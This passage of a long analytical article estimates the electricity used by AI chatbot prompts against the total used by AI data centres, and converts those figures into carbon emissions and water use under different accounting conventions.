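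These counts leave out use of the models through other companies' software. ICT Business reports that OpenAI processes more than 15 billion tokens a minute for these companies, or about 22 trillion a day. At roughly a thousand tokens per chat exchange, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts come to 2.5 trillion. The difference in electricity use is probably smaller, because much of the business traffic may be stored text that a model can reread with little computation. Still, the number of chat prompts clearly can't stand in for all use of OpenAI's models.

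### Yearly totals

The table multiplies several per-prompt energy figures by ChatGPT's prompt count from July 2025 and by 10 billion prompts a day, which may be near the current worldwide number. The last column shows the constant power draw that would produce each total.

| Energy per prompt | Prompts per day | Total per year (TWh) | Average power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 Wh (Google's median) | 2.5 billion | 0.22 | 25 |
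| 0.34 Wh (Altman's average) | 2.5 billion | 0.31 | 35 |
| 0.73 Wh (simulation, ordinary prompts) | 2.5 billion | 0.67 | 76 |
| 1.7 Wh (simulation, one in ten long) | 2.5 billion | 1.6 | 177 |
| 0.73 Wh (simulation, ordinary prompts) | 10 billion | 2.7 | 304 |
| 1.7 Wh (simulation, one in ten long) | 10 billion | 6.2 | 708 |

The 0.22 TWh figure is best treated as a lower limit for a service like Gemini with ChatGPT's traffic, because it was calculated with a median in place of a mean. Applying the simulation's mean-to-median ratios raises the estimate to between 0.4 and 0.9 TWh.

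Altman's figure is the only one from a company that might be a true mean. If it is, we can multiply it directly by the number of prompts, which gives 0.31 TWh, less than half the 0.67 TWh that the simulation gives for ordinary prompts. We don't know what Altman's figure includes or how it was calculated, so we can't explain the difference, and we have no more reason to accept 0.31 TWh than 0.67 TWh as the total for mid-2025.

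The highest total in the table is 28 times the lowest because it is based on 7 times as much energy per prompt and 4 times as many prompts.

The share of long prompts affects the energy figure most. Raising that share from zero to one in ten multiplies the total by 2.3, while a better measurement of an ordinary prompt would probably change it by less than a factor of two. Measuring the median more precisely would therefore do little to settle the argument about totals, and a chatbot company could help much more by publishing its mean energy per prompt.

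Agentic tasks could raise the mean further. If each task used 150 Wh, one per thousand prompts would add 0.15 Wh to the mean, or 0.5 TWh a year at 10 billion requests a day. One per hundred would add 1.5 Wh, or 5.5 TWh a year. OpenAI leaves Codex, its programming agent, out of its data on individual ChatGPT use, so the total for "chat" depends partly on how companies distinguish chatbots from agents.

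A reasonable range for the electricity used by all ordinary chat worldwide in 2026 is about 1 to 6 TWh. The low end assumes 5 billion prompts a day at 0.73 Wh per prompt, which gives 1.3 TWh, and the high end assumes 10 billion at 1.7 Wh. Both use energy figures for the models and chips of 2024 and early 2025. Newer chips should lower energy use per prompt and larger models should raise it, so the true total could be outside this range.

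### The American share

Americans sent about 13% of ChatGPT's prompts in July 2025. There were 330 million a day, or roughly one for every person in the country. Over a year, that gives:

330 million × 0.73 Wh × 365 = 88 GWh

That is about as much electricity as 8,400 American homes use. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, the total would be 29 GWh, and at 1.7 Wh it would be 205 GWh. The lower half of this range seems more likely for 2025, because most American users were on free chatbots that did little reasoning.

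To update the estimate and include other chatbots, we could assume that American use has grown as fast as use elsewhere and that ChatGPT has 46% of the market. Americans would then send between 1.0 and 1.5 billion prompts a day. At 1.7 Wh each, 1.5 billion prompts a day would use 0.9 TWh a year. This estimate is generous, since OpenAI reports that its user numbers have grown fastest in Africa and Asia.

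These totals cover the prompts that Americans send, wherever the data centres are. They are useful for studying Americans' habits, but estimating the demand on the American power grid requires knowing where the servers are. An American data centre may answer a prompt from Brazil, and OpenAI doesn't publish where it processes prompts. If American data centres had answered all 2.5 billion daily prompts in 2025, they would have used 0.67 TWh a year, more than seven times the 88 GWh for American users.

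Most countries have no published count of prompts, but one can be estimated by multiplying the number of users by the worldwide average of 3.6 prompts a day. India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to Superlines, which would mean about 360 million prompts a day and, at 0.73 Wh each, 96 GWh a year. But the average may fit India badly. Superlines reports that Indians use ChatGPT for coding about three times as much as the median country does, and coding prompts tend to be long. A national total estimated this way is precise enough to distinguish 0.1 TWh from 1 TWh, but not to show that one country uses 20% more than another.

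### Testing the total from 18 Wh per prompt

Tom's Hardware used the University of Rhode Island's 18 Wh estimate for GPT-5 to derive a much larger total of up to 45 GWh a day, or 16 TWh a year. Windows Central compared the daily figure to the electricity use of 1.5 million American homes, and described it as the model's energy demand rather than an upper limit.

OpenAI's reported computing capacity provides a check on this total that requires no data on individual prompts. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, put that capacity at 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), interprets these figures as year-end capacities, and most likely as the peak power of the computing equipment, without cooling and other overhead. The capacity covers research and training as well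 as answering prompts.

Using 45 GWh a day requires a constant 1.9 gigawatts. About 1.7 gigawatts of that would go to the computers, if the lab assumed the same PUE of 1.12 as in its earlier work. OpenAI had less capacity than that when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about 1.2 gigawatts if its capacity grew at a steady percentage rate over the year. Even if OpenAI had stopped all research and training and run every chip at full power, it could have supplied only about 13 Wh per prompt.

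A more realistic limit is lower, at about 4.5 Wh for each of the 2.5 billion prompts. It assumes that half of the capacity served customers and that those machines drew 70% of their peak power on average. The half is a guess, while the 70% matches the simulation's assumption for busy servers. The 4.5 Wh would also have to cover images, video and business customers.

The estimate is still implausibly high after OpenAI's growth since then. With more than 800 million weekly users at the end of 2025, ChatGPT would have received about 2.9 billion prompts a day. At 18 Wh each, the computers processing them would have needed about 1.9 gigawatts, all the capacity that OpenAI had by then. BestBrokers' total of 17.2 TWh a year is implausible for the same reason, because it assumes even more energy per prompt.

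The test can rule out very high totals, but it can't show which of the lower ones is right. At 1.7 Wh per prompt, ChatGPT would have needed less than a sixth of OpenAI's estimated capacity in August 2025, and at 0.73 Wh about a sixteenth, so both figures are possible.

Even if 5% of prompts needed enough reasoning to use 18 Wh and the rest averaged 0.73 Wh, the mean would be only 1.6 Wh. ChatGPT would then use about 1.5 TWh a year, less than a tenth of what it would use if every prompt took 18 Wh.

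## Chat compared with all the electricity AI data centres use

The range of 1 to 6 TWh a year for all ordinary chat is a bottom-up estimate, calculated by multiplying the energy per prompt by the number of prompts. A top-down estimate starts from the number of servers that companies have installed and the power those servers draw. It can't separate chat from other uses of the same servers, but it needs no assumptions about prompts, so it provides an independent total to compare with the chat estimate.

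### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

The most widely cited top-down figures come from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, its 2026 report. (The agency itself calls the method "bottom-up", because it adds up individual servers.) Its analysts start with market researchers' figures for the number of servers shipped each year. They assume a lifetime for each type of server, which tells them how many are still running, and then work out a server's average power:

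average power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the server's computing capacity in use. The maximum is the most power a server draws in practice, which for AI servers is lower than the manufacturer's rating. The analysts then add the electricity used by storage drives and by network equipment inside the building, and multiply the total by a PUE that depends on the region and the type of data centre.

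The server that Oviedo and colleagues modelled draws 2.7 kW when idle and 11.3 kW at full load. At 60% utilisation it would average 7.9 kW. With a PUE of 1.13, the IEA's 2025 average for the largest technology companies' data centres, it would use about 78 MWh a year. Two million of these servers would use about 156 TWh a year.

Utilisation is one of the weaker inputs. If the same server ran at 70% utilisation instead of 50%, it would use a quarter more electricity. The IEA takes its utilisation rates, server lifetimes and power draws from a study of American data centres and applies them to the whole world. The shipment figures are commercial estimates, and some servers wait months for a building or grid connection after leaving the factory.

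Company reports can confirm only part of the total. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the IEA's worldwide figure for that year. Even for this group, the IEA had to work out Amazon's electricity use from the company's water figures.

### The IEA's figures for 2025

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts the 2024 total at around 415 TWh, with growth averaging 12% a year over the five years to 2024. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

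Ritchie estimates that AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh, a little less than a third of the total. This fits the IEA's projection that these data centres will use around 465 TWh in 2030, after a "more than threefold" increase. If 155 TWh is right, the 50% rise added about 52 TWh in one year. All data centres added about 70 TWh, so AI-focused ones accounted for roughly three quarters of the growth.

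The 155 TWh figure is for AI-focused data centres, which the IEA defines as those with large numbers of servers with accelerators. It only approximates the electricity used by AI, because it leaves out accelerators in ordinary data centres and includes any non-AI work done in AI-focused ones. Ritchie treats it as an estimate for AI as a whole, which seems reasonable as long as nobody treats it as precise.

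### A count based on chip packaging

De Vries-Gao (2025), the researcher behind the old figure of 3 Wh per prompt, made an independent estimate in *Artificial intelligence*, based on a bottleneck in chip manufacturing rather than on server shipments. Nearly all leading accelerators go through a step at the Taiwanese company TSMC that packages the processor and its memory in one unit. Analysts put TSMC's capacity for this step at about 126,500 silicon wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. The number of packages that fit on a wafer depends on their size. For the generation that includes Nvidia's H100, it is 29. De Vries-Gao used these figures to estimate how many accelerators Nvidia and its competitor AMD had made, and how much power they would draw.

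| Step | Nvidia and AMD | All manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of accelerators made in 2023 and 2024 | 3.8 GW | 6.7 GW |
| Including the rest of each server | 6.8 GW | 12.0 GW |
| At 65% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2 | 5.3 GW | 9.4 GW |
| Electricity over the whole of 2025 | 46 TWh | 82 TWh |

The right-hand column is less certain. Nvidia and AMD used 57% of the packaging capacity, and much of the rest went to custom chips such as Google's TPUs, whose dimensions and power draw are secret. De Vries-Gao assumed that these chips need as much power per wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's. The 82 TWh estimate also ranges from 64 to 102 TWh when utilisation varies from 55 to 75% and PUE from 1.1 to 1.3.

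Even 82 TWh is only about half of the IEA-based figure of 155 TWh, but it excludes every chip made in 2025. TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again that year, and de Vries-Gao calculated that this could raise the power draw to 23 GW by the end of December. If the draw rose steadily from 9.4 to 23 GW, it would average about 16 GW and the year's total would be about 142 TWh, close to the IEA-based figure. Some of the agreement is probably luck, because the 23 GW was a forecast and new chips take time to install. Still, one estimate is based on wafers and the other on server shipments, so their agreement makes an error of more than a factor of two in the 155 TWh look unlikely.

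### Ritchie's missing 98%

Ritchie compared the 155 TWh with the IEA's deliberately high estimate for chat, 3.65 TWh a year for 10 billion prompts a day at 1 Wh each:

3.65 TWh ÷ 155 TWh = 2.4%

Ritchie rounds this to 2% and asks what used the other 98%. The range of 1 to 6 TWh gives about 1 to 4%. Both estimates are probably a little high for 2025, because they assume 10 billion prompts a day, which is closer to the traffic of late 2026. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts in mid-2025 would have used 0.7 to 1.6 TWh over a year, or at most about 1% of the 155 TWh.

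The IEA also calculates that answering every conventional web search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year. This is probably not independent evidence, because it appears to come from the same multiplication. The agency also uses a figure of about 10 billion searches a day.

The result does resolve an older concern about chat's electricity use. In an interview for Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*, de Vries-Gao said that Google would need as much power as Ireland if all nine billion of its daily searches became chatbot exchanges. Ireland uses roughly 30 TWh a year, which implies about 9 Wh per exchange. De Vries-Gao didn't expect this to happen, because the hardware would cost $100 billion and manufacturers couldn't supply it. Money is no longer the obstacle, since the largest technology companies spent more than four times that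 sum on capital investment in 2025. The claim was wrong because an exchange turned out to use far less than 9 Wh.

### Could the per-prompt figures be too low?

A simple explanation for the gap would be that prompts use much more energy than the published figures suggest. To use all 155 TWh, 10 billion prompts a day would have to average 42 Wh each. That is:

- 177 times Google's median of 0.24 Wh
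- 58 times the 0.73 Wh that the Microsoft team's simulation gives for ordinary prompts
- 25 times the 1.7 Wh it gives when one prompt in ten is very long

The per-prompt figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The mean for a real chatbot might be several times Google's median, and companies with half-empty servers would use more energy per prompt than the simulation suggests. But an error of 25 times or more would have to affect all of Google's metering, outside measurements of open models and the prices companies charge for using them. Even at 18 Wh per prompt, which OpenAI didn't have enough computing capacity to supply, chat would account for only 66 of the 155 TWh.

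OpenAI's capacity also sets a rough limit on chat's share. Assuming half of its computers served customers, the company could have supplied about 4.5 Wh for each ChatGPT prompt in August 2025. If every chatbot used that much per prompt, 10 billion prompts a day would use 16 TWh a year, about a tenth of the 155 TWh.

A higher estimate counts everything OpenAI does as part of ChatGPT, including research, training and sales to other businesses. If OpenAI's computing capacity grew at a steady percentage rate from 0.6 to about 1.9 GW over 2025, it averaged about 1.1 GW. At 70% of peak power and a PUE of 1.2, that comes to about 8 TWh for the year. OpenAI, which has the most popular chatbot, therefore probably used only about 5% of the electricity consumed by AI-focused data centres, and answering ChatGPT prompts took perhaps a twelfth to a fifth of OpenAI's share.

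The number of readers also limits how much electricity chat can use, so ordinary chat can't be the main use of AI-focused data centres. Kauf (2026) points out in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, that the electricity all data centres use today could generate more text than the world's adults could read in a year. If AI-focused data centres alone used their 155 TWh a year entirely on prompts of 0.73 Wh each, they would answer about 580 billion prompts a day, or 100 for every adult on Earth.

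### What the rest could be

According to the IEA, no company that has published a per-prompt figure has also said how it divides its computing among uses. Google's researchers reported that machine learning accounted for 10 to 15% of the company's total energy use from 2019 to 2021. Google has since stopped publishing this share and, de Vries-Gao reports, now calls the distinction between AI and other computing "not meaningful".

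Without a breakdown of the total by activity, we can still work out how much of each activity would use a significant share, which we set at a tenth of the total, or 15.5 TWh a year. The table shows the results. The energy figures for images and video are especially rough. The image figure is based on the IEA's statement that a high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a short text answer. The video figure is the *MIT Technology Review* estimate for the open model CogVideoX, not OpenAI's Sora.

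| Activity | Assumed energy | Amount needed to use 15.5 TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat prompts | 0.73 Wh each | 58 billion a day |
| AI answers in web search | 1 Wh each | 42 billion a day |
| Images | 3 Wh each | 14 billion a day |
| Five-second videos | 1 kWh each | 42 million a day |
| Heavy users of agents | 2.4 kWh a day each | 18 million people |
| Final training runs as large as Grok 4's | 0.31 TWh each | 50 a year |

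Training is the most obvious candidate. The 155 TWh would power 500 training runs of Grok 4's reported size, and only a handful of companies train models that large. But final runs made up less than a quarter of research computing costs at the three developers for which Epoch AI had data, so a company with one Grok-sized run a year might use at least 1.2 TWh on training and research together. Twenty such companies would use about 25 TWh, or 16% of the total.

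The IEA says AI's energy use has shifted "decisively" to inference, which implies that training takes less than half, but it gives no percentage. Disclosures under the EU's AI Act won't settle the question either, because developers of general-purpose models must disclose the energy used to train them but, as de Vries-Gao notes, not the energy used to run them.

Video generation could use a lot of electricity, because 42 million short clips a day is not implausible worldwide. But the 1 kWh estimate comes from a single model, and Ritchie found no good data on how many videos people generate. Images are less likely to use as much, since even a billion a day would use only about 1.1 TWh a year.

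Agents' electricity use is easier to estimate for one user than for the world. Ritchie gives the example of a heavy user who runs 24 tasks a day at 100 Wh each, or 2.4 kWh. Ten million people doing this every day would use about 9 TWh a year. There may not have been that many heavy users in 2025, when programming agents were still fairly new, so agents probably account for more of the electricity used in 2026 than of the 155 TWh used in 2025.

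Kauf infers from the size of the projected growth in electricity use and the level of investment that new uses such as agents will surge, but no one has measured the agents' share. If companies are building more capacity than customers will need, the investment would be evidence of optimism instead.

Ritchie's preferred explanation is that AI has spread through the rest of the internet, in search summaries, social media feeds, content moderation, advertising and translation. Search summaries can't account for very much of this electricity use. If answering every search with AI takes less than 4 TWh, the summaries that appear on some searches must take less, unless each one uses far more than 1 Wh.

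Recommendation and advertising systems are a more promising explanation for the 155 TWh. They run whenever someone scrolls through a feed, with no prompt to count, and were in use long before ChatGPT. Machine learning's old share of Google's electricity use, 10 to 15%, gives some sense of the scale, since it mostly predates chatbots. The same share of the 110 TWh that the four big companies used in 2024 would be 11 to 17 TWh. This is a rough illustration, because the other three may have used machine learning more or less than Google did. Some of these systems also run in ordinary data centres, whose electricity use isn't part of the 155 TWh.

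Businesses also use language models, for example in office software, customer service and financial modelling. Little of this use has a published volume, but OpenAI's sales to other companies came to more than 15 billion tokens a minute in 2026. If the models processed all of these as new input, at the 0.32 Wh per thousand tokens that Bistline and colleagues suggest, they would use about 2.5 TWh a year. If 95% were stored text that took a tenth as much energy to process, the total would be nearer 0.4 TWh. Output tokens would add to both figures. OpenAI's business traffic may therefore use about as much electricity as ChatGPT, but that is far too little to explain the gap between chat and all AI data centres. Other large sellers of AI models publish even less about their volumes.

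Top-down totals also include the electricity that servers use while idle. If a server were fully busy 60% of the time and idle for the rest, about 14% of its electricity would go to the idle hours, based on the power draws in Oviedo and colleagues' model. If that were typical of AI-focused data centres, idle servers would use about 21 TWh a year, several times as much as all chat. Some of that is part of running chatbots, and Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt already includes Gemini's share.

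A fairly plausible answer to Ritchie's puzzle is that several uses take 10 to 30 TWh each. The best-supported candidates are training and research, recommendation systems and idle capacity, although the support is only rough calculations that give figures of about the right size. These uses still leave more than half of the 155 TWh unexplained. Business use, video and agents could account for much of the remainder, and the total may also be overestimated. But even if AI-focused data centres used only half as much electricity as the IEA's figures imply, the 3.65 TWh for chat would still be less than 5% of their use.

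### Two opposite mistakes

If everyone had stopped using chatbots in 2025 and nothing else had changed, AI-focused data centres would have used perhaps 1 to 4% less electricity. Some people nevertheless attribute all AI electricity to chatbot users. Dividing 155 TWh by ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts gives 170 Wh per prompt, more than 200 times the simulation's average, but most of that electricity went to other companies and other products. News stories encourage a milder version of this mistake when they illustrate the growth of AI data centres with a person typing a question, because a reader could easily conclude that fewer questions would mean far fewer data centres.

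Chat accounts for only a small part of the electricity AI uses. The IEA's figure of "less than 1%" of data centre electricity covers only simple text queries, so it doesn't show that AI as a whole uses little. AI-focused data centres used about 40 times as much electricity as the IEA's generous estimate for chat, and the increase in their use in 2025 alone was about 14 times that estimate.

Better per-prompt measurements wouldn't correct this second mistake. In *The IEA Weighs in*, currentclimatedp, one of the peer reviewers of the IEA's 2025 report, thinks that we now have fairly good data on the energy a chatbot query uses, but that it is "telling us less and less about AI's overall energy demand". If the energy per prompt halved, the 3.65 TWh would fall to about 1.8 TWh, and AI-focused data centres would still use more than 150 TWh.

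## From electricity to carbon and water

To estimate the carbon dioxide emissions or water use from a prompt's electricity, researchers multiply the electricity by a rate in grams or litres per kilowatt-hour. The accounting rules allow several different rates, and for one large company the choice changes the carbon figure by a factor of almost 40.

### Contracts or the local grid

Location-based emissions are calculated from the average emissions of the grids that supply a company's data centres. Market-based emissions depend on the power the company has contracted to buy. A company that buys a solar farm's output can count an equal amount of its electricity use as carbon-free, even if its servers run at night on a grid that burns gas.

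Elsworth and colleagues give both rates for Google in 2024. The grid average was 345 g of CO2 per kWh. Google deducted 251 g for its purchases of clean power, which left 94 g. For the median Gemini prompt, which uses 0.24 Wh, the two rates give:

market-based: 0.00024 kWh × 94 g = 0.023 g

location-based: 0.00024 kWh × 345 g = 0.083 g

Making the hardware and burning fuel on site, for example in backup generators, add another 0.010 g. The total is therefore 0.033 g based on Google's electricity contracts (the market-based method) and 0.093 g based on the local grids. Google published only the market-based total, rounded to 0.03 g.

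The convention also affects how fast emissions appear to fall. Google reported that emissions from the electricity behind its median prompt fell 47-fold in a year, while energy use fell 33-fold. Most of the difference comes from contracts, because the market-based rate dropped from 135 to 94 g while the grid average dropped only from 366 to 345 g. Location-based emissions would have fallen about 35-fold.

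The gap between the conventions is much wider at Microsoft, so the choice of convention can reverse the ranking of two chatbots. *Not greenwashing, but still…* (Le Goff, 2025) compares the two companies' environmental reports. Microsoft's electricity in 2024 caused 10 million tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and 0.26 million by the market-based one. Divided by the 29.8 TWh it used, that is 334 g per kWh by the first method and 9 g by the second. For a prompt that used 0.31 Wh on Microsoft's servers, the location-based figure would be 0.10 g, slightly more than Gemini's 0.083 g. The market-based figure would be 0.003 g, about an eighth of Gemini's market-based figure.

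### Which convention to use

Proponents of market-based accounting argue that it rewards companies for buying clean power. A long contract can help a developer finance a new wind farm, but a location-based figure gives the buyer no credit for that. According to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*, Google's emissions from electricity and its own fuel fell 2% in 2025 although its electricity use rose 37%, which the company attributes to its clean-energy purchases.

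Google's location-based electricity emissions rose by about a third over the same year, from the 11.3 million tonnes Le Goff lists for 2024 to the 15.1 million Alphabet reported for 2025. Le Goff considers these figures more accurate because they reflect the power plants that actually run when the servers do. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* argues that current accounting rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. For instance, a contract with a wind farm that would have operated anyway lowers the buyer's reported emissions but doesn't reduce actual emissions.

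Timing is another weakness, since a company can match a year's consumption with a year's clean power and still rely on fossil fuels every evening. S&P Global (2026) reports that Google has started to buy certificates that record clean generation hour by hour. These address the timing problem but don't show whether a wind farm would have generated the power without the contract.

Location-based figures seem better for comparing chatbots and adding up totals. They assign the same emissions to every kilowatt-hour from a given grid, whoever buys it, and they avoid counting a wind farm twice, once for its buyer and again in the grid average that everyone else uses. Market-based figures are useful for judging how a company buys its power. Neither method measures the emissions caused by one extra prompt, because those depend on which power plants raise their output to meet the extra demand, often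 gas plants.

### Hardware and Mistral's study

Hardware accounts for a larger share of emissions as electricity gets cleaner. Google's figure of 0.010 g for hardware and on-site fuel is 11% of the location-based total but 30% of the market-based one. The hardware part covers the accelerators, processors and memory, but apparently not the data centre buildings. Google's supply-chain emissions rose significantly in 2025, largely because of AI construction. This explains why Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported record emissions for a year in which ESG Today reported a fall.

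Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (July 2025) uses a wider boundary. It summarises a life-cycle assessment that the company carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency. A 400-token answer from Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, caused 1.14 g of emissions and consumed 45 mL of water. Both figures include hardware manufacture and all the electricity for processors and cooling, but not users' devices. The carbon figure is location-based.

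Mistral's 1.14 g is 12 times Gemini's location-based 0.093 g. This comparison is fairer than one with Google's published 0.03 g, but it can't show which service is more efficient, because the models differ and Google didn't say how long its median answer was. Mistral reports that a model's impact is roughly proportional to its size. Mistral may also have had fewer users sharing each server.

The result is also hard to convert back into energy. If all 1.14 g came from electricity on an average grid, the answer would have used about 2.7 Wh. On the very clean French grid it would have taken more than 20 Wh, which is hard to believe for 400 tokens. Either much of the electricity came from dirtier grids or hardware manufacturing accounts for most of the total. Mistral doesn't publish the split, and it had to approximate the hardware's share because nobody has compiled reliable data on GPU manufacturing.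 It calls the study a first approximation.

Mistral also puts the emissions from training its Large 2 model at 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, the same amount as 18 billion answers produce. It is unclear from Mistral's wording whether that total includes the model's first 18 months of use.

### Water at the data centre and at the power plant

Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, which many data centres remove by evaporating water. Power plants also evaporate water for cooling, and water evaporates from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Researchers call the water evaporated at data centres on-site water, and the water evaporated at power plants and reservoirs off-site water.

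Withdrawal is the water taken from a river, aquifer or public supply, and consumption is the part that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Google's data centres consume about 80% of the water they withdraw. A power plant may return nearly all the water it withdraws, though often warmer.

Google's figure of 0.26 mL per prompt is on-site consumption only. Its data centres consume 1.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour that the computers use, so the calculation leaves out the 0.02 Wh of overhead:

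(0.24 − 0.02) Wh × 1.15 L per kWh = 0.25 mL

The small difference from 0.26 presumably comes from rounding.

The best-known higher estimate is for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, a study whose authors include Shaolei Ren, counted both kinds of water:

water = computer energy × (on-site rate + PUE × power-plant rate)

They assumed 4 Wh for a request with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. With average rates for Microsoft's American data centres and the American grid, the result is:

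4 Wh × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.14) L per kWh = 2.2 mL on site + 14.7 mL off site = 16.9 mL

Across the locations studied, total water use per response ranged from about 7 mL in Ireland to 48 mL in Washington State. The paper summarised this as a 500 mL bottle for roughly every 10 to 50 responses, or 10 to 50 mL each.

The American average for GPT-3 is 65 times Google's 0.26 mL for Gemini because of three differences in the published inputs. Including the water used by power plants multiplies the GPT-3 figure by 7.7, and the energy assumed for GPT-3 is 18 times as high as Gemini's. But Microsoft's data centres used only about half as much on-site water per kilowatt-hour as Google's. Multiplying these three factors gives roughly 65. The two figures cover different water use for different models, so both could be correct.

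The energy assumption is the weakest part of the higher estimate today. It comes from OpenAI's old statement that GPT-3 used about 0.4 kWh to write 100 pages, or about 4 Wh per page. Li and colleagues considered 4 Wh conservative, but it is more than ten times what an efficient service now appears to need for an ordinary prompt. At 0.3 Wh, with their other rates unchanged, the total falls to about 1.3 mL of water.

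Confusing withdrawal with consumption can cause an even bigger error. Li and colleagues project that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 but consume only 0.38 to 0.60 billion. Most of the withdrawn water would pass through power plants and return to its source. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) repeats the larger range as AI's "water footprint" without labelling it as withdrawal.

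### The dispute over Google's figures

Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao criticised Google's study in The Verge on the day it came out. Besides objecting to its use of a median, they complained that it left out the water used to generate Google's electricity. "You only see the tip of the iceberg," de Vries-Gao said of the water. They also said Google should have reported location-based emissions instead of market-based ones. Windows Central's *They're just hiding the critical information* also describes the water and emissions complaints.

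Ren also objected to Elsworth and colleagues describing their 0.26 mL as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 mL. The 45 mL estimate is Mistral's, the 50 mL estimate is the top of the range for GPT-3, and both include off-site water.

In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Andy Masley complains that The Verge accused Google of hiding its true water use but never told readers what it was. He calculates it using Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure for American power plants that supply data centres, which consume an average of 4.52 litres of water per kWh. This adds 1.36 mL of off-site water to Google's 0.26 mL, for a total of 1.62 mL per prompt, or about 32 drops instead of five.

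Masley's total is slightly too high because it is based on 0.3 Wh per prompt. With Google's figure of 0.24 Wh, the off-site water is 1.08 mL and the total is 1.3 mL, or 27 drops.

Masley accepts that Google's comparison with Ren's work was misleading, and that Google presented Ren's highest values as if they were typical. With off-site water included on both sides, a Gemini prompt uses about a thirteenth of the 16.9 mL for GPT-3, so the gap is one order of magnitude rather than two. Masley has the better case on whether Google hid information. Google's paper defines its water figure as cooling water in data centres and gives the location-based rate of 345 g, so any reader can do the conversion. But few people read past the abstract, which says only that a prompt "consumes the equivalent of five drops of water".

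The critics are right that the headline figures for carbon and water are both incomplete. Correcting them almost triples the carbon, to 0.09 g per median prompt, and raises the water about fivefold, to 1.3 mL. De Vries-Gao's remaining criticism still applies because it concerns Google's total footprint rather than the footprint of each prompt. He told The Verge that the company's total numbers look "really bad", and they have risen since.

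### What one terawatt-hour becomes

Yearly totals involve the same choices. The world averages in the table come from *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026). They estimate that generating 448 TWh for the world's data centres in 2025 caused 189 million tonnes of emissions and consumed 4.5 trillion litres of water, or 422 g and 10 litres per kWh.

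| What the figure counts | Rate per kWh | Result for 1 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Market-based emissions, Microsoft 2024 | 9 g | 9,000 tonnes |
| Market-based emissions, Google 2024 | 94 g | 94,000 tonnes |
| Location-based emissions, Google 2024 | 345 g | 345,000 tonnes |
| Emissions at the world average | 422 g | 422,000 tonnes |
| Hardware and on-site fuel, Google (to be added) | 42 g | 42,000 tonnes |
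| Water consumed on site, Google | 1.1 L | 1.1 billion litres |
| Water consumed by American power generation | 3.1 to 4.5 L | 3.1 to 4.5 billion litres |
| Water consumed by power generation, world average | 10 L | 10 billion litres |
| Water withdrawn by American power plants | 44 L | 44 billion litres |

At Google's location-based rate, and including its hardware, 1 TWh causes about 390,000 tonnes of emissions. On-site and American off-site water consumption together come to 4 to 6 billion litres per TWh. All ordinary chat may use 1 to 6 TWh in a year, which at these rates means about 0.4 to 2.3 million tonnes of emissions and 4 to 34 billion litres of water.

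The on-site rate varies most between companies. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) compiles 2024 data for 12 operators of American data centres, whose on-site water consumption ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kWh of computer energy. Google is near the top of that range, so applying its figure to most other large companies would overstate their cooling water.

### Why a litre matters more in some places

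Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a power plant emits it, but the effect of water use depends on where the water is used, because a wet region can't easily send its surplus to a dry one.

Aczel and colleagues show that the emissions and water consumption of electricity generation differ between countries. Per kilowatt-hour, India's emissions are 51% above the world average, those of the United States are 18% below it, and those of France, Sweden and Switzerland are about 90% below. But clean grids can use a lot of water. Brazil relies heavily on hydropower, so its emissions are 77% below average while its water consumption is 191% above. At these rates, generating the 0.24 Wh for a Gemini prompt would cause 0.02 g of emissions and consume 7 mL of water in Brazil, compared with 0.10 g and 2.4 mL on an average grid.

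The study's worldwide water total is probably too high, because it applies an average of 10 litres per kilowatt-hour to all data centres. Almost half of them are in the United States, where water use is at most about 6 litres per kilowatt-hour by the study's own figures. The total also leaves out on-site cooling water, but adding Google's rate for it to the US figure would still give less than 10 litres.

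Even a correct number of litres can mislead, because water is scarcer in some places than in others. In the GPT-3 estimates, a response takes 48 mL in Washington and 30 mL in Arizona. Most of Washington's water evaporates in power generation, much of it from reservoirs on large rivers. Arizona's data centres are in a desert and use more water on site, 6.5 mL per response against 3.8 mL. To allow for such differences, researchers weight each litre by how scarce water is where it comes from. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites earlier work in which the American West and Southwest had about 20% of the country's servers but about 70% of the industry's scarcity-weighted water footprint.

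On-site and off-site water use also affect different places. A Harvard study of 472 large American data centres, described in Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), estimates that they consume about 300 billion litres a year, three quarters of it through power generation. The remaining quarter, used for cooling, puts pressure on towns near the data centres, sometimes in river basins already short of water. Han and colleagues point out that power plants mostly use water that isn't fit to drink, while data centres usually take treated drinking water from the public supply. Cooling can therefore be a bigger problem for a town than power generation, even though it uses less water.

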